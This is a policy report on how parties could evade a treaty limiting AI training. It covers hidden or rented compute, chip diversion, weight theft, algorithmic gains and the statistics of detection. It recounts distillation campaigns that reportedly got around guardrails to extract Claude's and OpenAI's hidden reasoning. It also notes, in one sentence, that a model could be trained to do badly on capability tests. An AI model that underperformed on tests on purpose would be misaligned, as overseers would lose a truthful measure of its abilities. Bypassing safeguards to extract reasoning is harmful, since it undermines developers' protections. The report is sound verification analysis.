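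The records also depend on the provider's honesty. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) says that Megaspeed received Nvidia's approval within four days of its founding in 2023 and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found empty server racks and no AI chips, according to Soeriaatmadja's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). A cloud company can thus be a front for smuggling, and asking for its customer list would not expose that. The raid exposed it in this case, but only because Indonesia agreed to act on a foreign request.

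### Checking customers

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and governments could set similar rules for cloud companies. These companies would verify who owns and controls each customer, ask what large orders are for, and report any order above a threshold.

The United States has moved partway toward this. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China. The House committee says the conditions include screening customers and controlling remote access. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports might expose a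 careless customer of an honest provider, but a provider that depended on the customer's business would have little reason to report them.

The strictest rule so far took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Suppliers and data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

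BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about

989 × 16 = 15,824,

so the threshold is about 758 H100s. These could perform 10^24 FLOP in 15 days but would need 42 years to perform 10^27. The rule would therefore catch a single site running a very large training run, but it would miss many runs that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban. That draft requires registration at 16 H100-equivalents, about a forty-seventh as many.

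Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should stop one operator from splitting a large customer's computing among its own buildings. It may not stop a customer from renting from several unconnected companies. Forty-two sites just under the threshold could together perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, ignoring the efficiency lost by spreading out the run. The training software might link the sites closely enough to bring them under the rule, but the operators might not know about one another.

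To close this gap, providers would have to send their records to a common authority that could add up each customer's orders. Without one, a cheater that splits its order among ten providers is less likely to be caught if each provider is less than about a tenth as likely to report it as a single provider filling the whole order would be. If the records were pooled, splitting the order would help only if the cheater also used a different false identity with each provider.

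The rule also requires a data center to get a license if it starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after receiving its chips. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much less to operators that don't need more American chips.

Congress could give BIS more direct powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict cloud access in the same way as exports. The House committee recommends the bill, and the House passed it in January 2026. 황, writing in mid-November, mentions that vote but no action by the Senate. For now, the American approach relies mainly on controlling the chips, and BIS describes the November rule as aimed at foreign data centers. The committee separately recommends restrictions on cloud companies inside the United States,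 where serving a Chinese customer would not require exporting a chip.

A few days before BIS released the new rule, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Negotiations over an AI agreement would give cheaters much more warning, so verifiers would need to see existing rental contracts as well as new ones.

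### Cheap to start, easy to interrupt

A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting them would cost about $560,000, while buying enough H100s to finish in four months would cost about $3 million. Renting also spares the customer from building a site, arranging power and hiring technicians. At 10^27 FLOP, the rent would be about $560 million, and few providers would have 100,000 suitable chips idle. Aolani's 25-fold expansion for ByteDance suggests that such an order may require new construction, which would be visible in satellite images and to chip suppliers.

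Renting chips abroad would benefit a cheater about as much as owning them, since a rented H100 trains a model just as well. But the cheater would have to trust foreigners with the project. Staff at the provider might talk, the host country's intelligence service might copy the model, and the provider could cut off access at any time. A government running a secret weapons project might find these risks unacceptable, while a private developer evading its own government's rules might accept them.

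A provider may act quickly under pressure. DayOne began contacting lenders on November 24, shortly after the United States put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a trade blacklist, and said that it was ending the Speedmatrix contract. But Indonesian police had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary many months earlier, long enough for a customer to complete a large training run. Losing access halfway through might not stop the customer, because it could continue elsewhere from its latest checkpoint. Cutting off access no longer helps once the customer has downloaded the finished model.

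### Hosts outside the agreement

The hardest case for verifiers is a data center in a country that has not signed the agreement, because the data center itself breaks no rule. A large undeclared data center would be evidence of a breach in a country that had signed, but an ordinary business in one that had not. Satellites could show its size and power supply but not who its customers were, and the host country would have no duty to let inspectors in or make the operator hand over its records. Verifiers could therefore get almost none of the evidence that a party was cheating by renting it.

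Hosts may also have a strong financial reason to ask few questions. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites a Reuters report that one customer, probably ByteDance, provided 69 percent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. The two largest customers together provided 84.3 percent. In October, DayOne obtained about $3.67 billion in additional financing to expand in the Malaysian state of Johor. An operator that has borrowed billions to serve one or two tenants can hardly afford to lose them, and a government that wants the investment may be reluctant to interfere.

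The parties' main leverage is that non-parties need their chips. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the American export control system. Parties to an agreement could similarly sell chips only to countries that register the chips, identify large customers and admit inspectors. The cloud restriction in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep non-parties from using the parties' data centers, but stopping a party from renting computing abroad would require a restriction on its use of data centers in non-party countries.

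Conditions on chip sales would work best if the United States and China applied the same ones, since a host refused by one could otherwise buy from the other. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's, so American conditions alone would be quite effective for now. They would have less effect on chips that non-parties already own. DayOne also wants to sell shares in the United States, which gives it another reason to follow American rules. A state-owned operator would be much harder to persuade if its data center were already full of chips and it had no plans to sell shares there.

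## Could a party gain banned capabilities without a large training run?

A party might gain a banned capability without the hidden, diverted or rented chips it would need for a forbidden training run. It could copy another developer's model, either by stealing it or by training on its answers. It could also find a training method that needs less computing, or get more capability from a model it already has. Inspectors who correctly counted every chip and operation could still miss all of these methods.

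### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn how to reach a result as well as the result itself. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts at tasks.

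Distillation is mostly uncontroversial. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distill someone else's model without permission.

A rough calculation shows how little computing this takes. The largest campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed in February 2026 involved 13 million exchanges with Claude. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and the student used 100 billion parameters to process each token. Both figures are assumptions. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data would take

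6 × 10^11 × 2,000 × 13,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about a sixtieth of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Their draft would require approval for training of this size, but an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in less than 12 days. Even if the exchanges were five times as long, the total would stay below the draft's 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model. However, the student must already be a capable model, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers still need a minimum amount of computing to distill effectively, but gives no figure.

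### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a much larger campaign from May to July 2026, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. It used more than 3,500 accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

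| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from account and network records. Some details of the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The questions were also evidence, because they arrived in huge numbers, followed a few templates and concentrated on abilities such as coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

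Other American developers have reported the same thing. The House Select Committee on the CCP says OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract reasoning, and that DeepSeek's R1 model used phrases and reasoning patterns like those of OpenAI's models. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models and said that such attacks did not come only from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, beginning in early July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of this effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

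The American government went further in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, called it the core of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

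China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese developers (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the accusation about fraudulent accounts, which is the hardest part to defend as normal practice. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where normal practice ends and fraud begins.

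Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check their records. But three American developers have reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic says that others in the industry corroborated some of its findings. Chinese companies therefore probably collected data on a large scale, but how much they gained is far less certain. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI depends on distillation, so the agencies' word "core" goes beyond the published evidence.

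### How good is the copy?

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports training some student models on a teacher model's exact reasoning and others on summaries of that reasoning, using tasks in coding and defensive computer security. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students trained on the exact reasoning did better, even after some reinforcement learning. This suggests that a copier who sees only final answers or summaries gains less capability than one who sees the exact reasoning.

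Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. Distillation may have kept the gap small, but talented researchers, smuggled chips and rented data centers may have too, and nobody has separated their effects.

A copy also tends to be uneven. A student learns what its developer asks the teacher about, so a campaign aimed at coding may add little elsewhere. The developer has to collect new data each time the teacher improves, as MiniMax did. The teacher's answers do not reveal how it was trained, so a company can copy one model without learning to build the next. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers have released distilled models without adequate protection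 against misuse in biology and hacking. This would give everyone else reason for concern, even if a cheating government did not mind.

### Making distillation harder

Because a distiller needs the teacher's answers, the teacher's owner can see the campaign and interfere with it. By October, Anthropic had early evidence that new defenses had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent. Stopping 90 percent of the Alibaba campaign would have left about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns together, while stopping 99 percent would have left 1.5 million. The evidence is early and comes from the company itself, so it does not settle where in that range the true reduction falls.

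OpenAI reports similar progress. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. One success in 500 attempts would still give a persistent distiller some data, but the failed attempts would give the model's owner many chances to close the account. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues warn in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some defenses look effective only until the distiller trains its model further.

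Defenses also burden honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the agents' reasoning, since it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. Checks on accounts can miss distillers who never contact the company. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

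The resellers are easier to find. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, one Chinese reseller openly advertises its service for distillation, and another supplies more than 70 smaller firms and handles over $1 million of model use a day. If China joined an agreement that banned unauthorized distillation, it could close these businesses. But a state that wanted to cheat would not need resellers to advertise, and it could run a smaller operation of its own.

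It is unclear whether American law forbids distillation. Lohn was not certain that it violated the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which he thought might help make the practice explicitly illegal. In mid-November Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and the House committee wants the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the department had put no company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

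An international agreement would have the same gap unless negotiators added a clause on distillation, because a cap on training FLOP does not forbid a party from querying a foreign model. The clause would need to define which distillation is unauthorized. The House committee suggests covering anyone who gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms of service that prohibit training a competing model. The terms-of-service provision would let each company decide what counted as a breach. Governments might prefer a narrower rule based on deception.

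### Stealing a model's weights

Someone who steals the file containing a model's parameters, also called its weights, gets the whole model at once, including abilities that no distiller would have thought to ask about. The thief needs no training run, can remove the safeguards, and can train the model further. The owner also can't recall a stolen file, whereas it can cut off a distiller halfway through.

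A party could also steal models that are not publicly available. Lohn gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its skill at finding security flaws. A government outside that group could not distill Mythos or even test it, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities.

There is little public evidence of such thefts. Lohn explains why China might want American weights and algorithms, but he describes no case in which it obtained a frontier model's weights. In the closest case in the House committee's report, an American court convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a startup in China. The files described infrastructure and were not model weights.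 The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

A developer can limit how many people and programs can read the weights, and how fast data can leave the building. If the owner held unexplained outgoing traffic below 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send out the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model. That limit would give the owner time to notice, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

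Lohn doubts the companies are ready. Many are young, have little experience of sophisticated espionage, and make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their models. He thinks the laws in California and New York require cybersecurity only in general terms. He recommends specific federal requirements for developers with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue, which could afford to meet them. He suggests that if Congress does not act, the federal cybersecurity agency might issue directives, as another agency has done for pipelines and railroads.

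Verification could make theft easier, because inspectors who check training runs need access to data centers, code and sometimes models, and an intelligence service would want its own people among them. Governments would need the isolated computers proposed for checking declared data centers to work before letting rivals near their best models.

### Why copying mostly lets a cheater catch up

A model copied through distillation or theft is rarely better than the original. If the compliant parties stopped improving their models, a cheater half a year behind might catch up by copying them, but it would then have nothing left to copy. Copying is therefore most useful to a party far behind the leaders and would gain little for one already at the frontier.

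There are exceptions. A developer might combine the strengths of several teachers in one student. A student that learns by attempting tasks can also surpass the model that grades it, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A thief might take a model that its owner had trained illegally or never released. The most serious exception is probably research. Anthropic's paper *2028* predicts that frontier models will do more and more of the work of building their successors. A cheater could use a stolen model to look for better training methods, whose gains have no comparable ceiling.

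### Doing more with less computing

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. They improve the design of the model, choose better data or change how the model learns. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

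C / g^t

after t years. At the sixfold rate, a cluster of 16 H100s that needs two years for a given result today would need four months if it started a year later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^25 FLOP capability needs 10^24 | Years until a 10^27 FLOP capability needs 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 17.0 |

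The slower rates matter because an agreement would reduce the computing power and the number of people devoted to research, though nobody knows how much this would slow progress. The sixfold figure is also an average, and a method that works well in a large training run may help less in a small one.

A fixed limit on training compute can miss frontier models. In Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The 10^27 FLOP prohibitions proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would therefore not have stopped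 these models. Their developer might have needed a license, since both plans require one above 10^25. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 leaves more room for error, but by the table's first row, it would lose a tenfold margin in 15 or 16 months.

In the same piece, Kaplan wrote that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *2028* similarly argues that better algorithms multiply the value of computing but do not replace it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic wrote that paper to argue for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress hardware, but the argument is still reasonable. It implies that limits on chips would slow the search for better methods as well as the training runs. A cheater may still need fewer chips for research than for training a frontier model, because small experiments can point to a method that later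 works in a large run, although some mislead.

A party that found such a method in secret could move ahead of others without exceeding any limit. It might train a declared model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, report the total correctly, and get the capabilities that others would expect from several times as much compute. A party could also steal a method. An algorithm may be a few pages of notes or an idea in one researcher's head, which is much easier to take than 2 terabytes of weights. Lohn notes that China has recruited AI researchers with both rewards and pressure, and a new employee can bring knowledge without stealing any files.

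### Getting more from a permitted model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a party could start from one that another developer trained with a great deal of computing, and use its own computing only for improvements. The draft treaty's limit on further training makes this harder, but a party could violate it with a single unregistered cluster. Lohn says Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, but *2028* says Chinese developers now appear to be keeping their best models private. If this continues, open-weight models will fall further behind the frontier.

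A party can also let a finished model spend longer on each problem, either by writing out more reasoning or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos's earlier estimate is that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training, which would be a very large gain for anyone with a few hard questions. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an ordinary answer took 10,000 tokens, one with a thousand times as much reasoning would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in about two minutes at full speed, though real systems might take several times longer.

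This would suit a government that wanted to find a flaw in an enemy's software or solve a problem in weapons design. It would be much less useful for running an economy or an army of AI workers, because every answer would require the extra computation again. One million such answers would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's limit on training. Aguirre's cap on how fast a system may run would restrict the largest uses but would hardly affect a small cluster working on one problem.

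The party could also keep the best answers and train the model on them, so that it learned to produce such answers quickly. This is called distillation, here with the same model as teacher and student. The training would count toward the limit, but most current rules would not count the far larger amount of computing used to produce the answers.

### Lower limits, tests and restrictions on research

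The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the compute threshold as they improve. To keep up with sixfold annual progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, 2.8 × 10^22 after two and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. A single H100, or three high-end gaming cards together, could reach the last figure in about 54 days. Enforcing that limit would mean monitoring universities, small companies and hobbyists, whom the draft treaty deliberately leaves alone. Regulators would also have to base each new limit on known methods, and a cheater might be using a method unknown to them.

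Governments could instead test what models can do. If a party's model was much better than its declared training could explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. But the test result would not show which rule the developer broke, if any. Anthropic argues that much of the rapid Chinese progress that observers credited to innovation came from distillation. Inspectors would have to consider both explanations, as well as hidden chips. They could look for phrases and habits copied from another model, as OpenAI did with R1, and ask to see the training code. But they could not test a secret model, and a developer might train a declared model to do badly on the tests.

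The remaining option is to limit research itself, which would address algorithmic progress most directly. Scher guesses that a ban might cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to 10 percent of its earlier pace, efficiency would grow by about 20 percent a year instead of sixfold, and the compute needed for a given capability would take nearly 39 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers who kept working would choose the most promising ideas first.

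Such a ban would also hold back beneficial work, because the discoveries that make a dangerous model cheaper to train also make useful models cheaper, and some safety research improves capabilities. Governments would have to decide which experiments and publications to forbid, and scientists would object to a level of secrecy that has few peacetime precedents outside weapons research. A small team working on algorithms needs no conspicuous building and makes no unusual purchases, so verifiers would depend mainly on insiders, code reviews and records of how researchers used their chips. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it but more computing power, which inspectors have a better chance of detecting than new ideas.

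## How do the routes compare on cost, detectability and payoff?

The table below compares the routes on cost, detectability and payoff, using evidence that varies a lot in quality. "Measured" means that someone counted or tested the thing, "modeled" means that the value was calculated using assumptions, and "judged" means that it rests on opinion. The times and rents assume that each H100-equivalent runs at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP/s, so every run takes two and a half times as long as it would at full speed.

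| Route | Cost | Detectability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data center, 10,000 H100-equivalents | $450 million (modeled) | High if undisguised, uncertain if disguised (judged) | 10^25 FLOP in a month (modeled) |
| Hidden site, 1,000 H100-equivalents | $45 million (modeled) | A satellite classifier found none of four sites below 10 MW (measured) | 10^24 FLOP in a month (modeled) |
| Dispersed training | Hardware for 10^24 FLOP, $1.6 million; for 10^26, $3.8 billion (modeled) | Low for a few sites, higher for thousands (judged) | The 10^26 run equals 2.1 × 10^25 in one cluster (modeled) |
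| Diverted chips | About $18,000 per H100-equivalent in the largest alleged case (modeled) | Investigators find perhaps a quarter, plausibly 10% to 80% (judged) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 (modeled) |
| False reports from declared sites | Little extra hardware (judged) | High for 10^27 FLOP, low for 10^24 without thousands of checks (modeled) | 10^27 FLOP in 290 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents (modeled) |
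| Rented foreign computing | $1.4 million for 10^24 FLOP, $140 million for 10^26 (modeled) | Low if the host is outside the agreement (judged) | 10^26 FLOP in 36 days on the largest reported order (modeled) |
| Distillation | $22,000 of rented computing, plus the teacher's answers (modeled) | Anthropic exposed four large campaigns (measured) | Part of the teacher's ability (judged) |
| Theft of weights | No estimate | Unknown, since the original stays in place (judged) | The whole model (judged) |
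| Better training methods | No estimate | Low without insiders or code reviews (judged) | At most about a sixfold saving in computing a year (modeled) |

For a run of 10^24 FLOP, renting, using two small sites and hiding one larger site would all cost between about $1 million and $45 million. Many companies could afford any of these, so cost matters little in choosing between them. The differences are large at 10^26 FLOP, where renting would cost about $140 million and the $450 million data center could finish the run in 290 days. Dispersed training would cost far more and achieve much less, so it makes sense mainly for a party that expects verifiers to find any large site.

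The evidence on detectability is weaker than the evidence on cost or payoff. One of the two measured entries is based on only four buildings. The other can't be converted into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many distillation campaigns Anthropic missed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling is more than twice the total in public allegations, so a catalog should give both figures.

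### The chance of finishing unseen

A worked example shows how a yearly chance of discovery translates into a cheater's odds. Suppose a party hides 10,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster. In a day they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

If verifiers have a chance d of finding the site in any year, and that chance is spread evenly over the year, a run of t days finishes unseen with probability

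(1 − d)^(t/365).

| Training run | Days | If d is 20% | If d is 50% | If d is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 | 84% | 58% | 16% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,894 | 17% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |

All three values of d are invented. Even at 90 percent, which would be impressive for any inspectorate, a party would probably complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. Its chance of completing a run of 10^26 FLOP depends almost entirely on d. The larger run would also be valuable, since by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing than that.

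Several other assumptions matter as much as d. If the chips reached only 20 percent utilization, the 10^26 run would take 579 days, and with d at 50 percent its chance of finishing undetected would fall from 58 to 33 percent. The formula also counts risk only from the start of training, though verifiers could notice the site during construction. A year of construction at the same risk would halve every figure in the 50 percent column, leaving 47 percent for the 10^25 run and 29 percent for the 10^26 run. Verifiers therefore have good reason to concentrate on purchases and construction.

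A smaller site is not necessarily safer, because the cheater would be exposed for longer. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the 10^25 run would take ten times as long. If the larger site had a 50 percent chance of being discovered each year, the smaller one would be safer only if its yearly chance was below about 7 percent. That is quite possible, because a 1 MW building looks ordinary.

The least realistic assumption may be that the risk is spread evenly. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites have a flaw that verifiers would spot in the first week, and the other half have none. The yearly chance of discovery is still 50 percent, but the 10^25 and 10^26 runs both finish unseen half the time, so a longer run carries no extra risk. Real sites are probably somewhere between these extremes.

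### How detection methods combine

Verifiers would use several methods at once. If method i finds a site with probability p_i, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Three methods that each work 30 percent of the time would together work 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this effect when they say that combining independent methods would make sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents easier to find.

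The formula overestimates detection when a single weakness can defeat several methods. Suppose all three methods depend on someone inside the project talking. In half of all projects the staff are loyal and none of the methods works, while in the other half each works 60 percent of the time. Each method still has a 30 percent success rate overall, but together they find only 47 percent of projects. With six such methods, the formula would give 88 percent, but the true figure would be just under 50. Adding more methods of the same kind could not raise it above 50, because they would all fail when the staff are loyal.

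The exact chance that every method misses is the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses when the first has missed, and so on. Verifiers will rarely know those conditional chances. If they know only that three methods each succeed 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds could be from 30 percent, if all three find the same sites, to 90 percent, if each finds different ones.

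Dependence between detection methods sometimes helps the verifiers. A party that runs gas generators to stay out of the power company's records gives off more heat, so evading one method makes another more likely to succeed. Analysts who multiplied the separate probabilities of evading each method would underestimate that party's risk of being caught.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each of six methods wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites a year, together they would flag about 59 in every thousand. With thousands of buildings to consider, the draft treaty's 20 inspections a year per country would not be enough to visit every flagged site. Verifiers would have to decide which combinations of weak signs justified a visit, and a stricter rule would let more real violations through.

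### Six layers and what they share

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent. They argue that a full version of any one layer could be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records traces of what each chip does | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
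| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Check that declared work accounts for the power used | They probably need separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Help staff to report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well |
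| National intelligence | Gathers information through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Satellite images and public records are not on the list. Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because they consider them less robust.

The layers overlap more than "largely independent" suggests. Whistleblower programs, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on the same group of people, so a government could weaken all three by choosing a loyal team. Network taps and analog sensors would probably both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so a party that had tampered with a shared cluster could deceive both. If each of the six layers had a 30 percent chance of success and all were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88 percent. If the three personnel layers always succeeded or failed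 together, and so did the taps and sensors, there would in effect be only three independent layers, and the chance would fall to 66 percent. The true figure is probably in between, since a foreign agency could still break into a computer even if the whole team were loyal.

This problem would be worse in an agreement signed soon, because it would begin with the personnel layers, which share the most obvious weakness. Those layers need much less preparation than the three hardware layers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

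Baker and colleagues also note that a party might refuse to cooperate. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Verifiers would then not need to prove what was in a building they could not enter, which would help most against routes that leave few traces outside.

### Scoring routes together

The table lists routes separately, but a cheater would usually need more than one. Diverted chips are useless without a building and power, and a hidden building needs chips. For example, a party might face a 20 percent chance of discovery when it diverts the chips, 30 percent when it builds the site and 10 percent when it trains the model. Each step looks fairly safe, but the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50 percent.

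Combining routes can also make cheating easier. Suppose a party wants a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train with the usual methods. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 289 days to train it. If the party stole a method that was six times as efficient, the same site could produce the model in about 48 days. An analyst who scored the theft and the small site separately might worry about neither, because the stolen method can't produce a model without chips and the site would be slow without the method.

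The same applies to distillation. It needs a capable student model, which a party could download, steal or train in secret, and each choice leaves different traces. Scores should therefore describe complete plans, from the first chip or stolen file to the finished model. The table's nine rows give 36 pairs and 511 combinations of any size. Many of these make no sense, and the rest are too many to study, but a small group of analysts could go through the pairs.

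### The most detailed estimate of a secret project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to model a complete plan for cheating. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors recommend this plan rather than predict it. Under the plan, AI research is public, and training continues in data centers that both countries monitor. A supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, estimates how much computing a cheating government could keep for itself and how far it could advance its AI with it.

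The estimate starts with existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario. Governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project concludes that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The supplement estimates with 80 percent confidence that a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

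In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of 1 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. AI Futures Project argues that so small a share would make the project very slow, because computing power is a main driver of AI progress.

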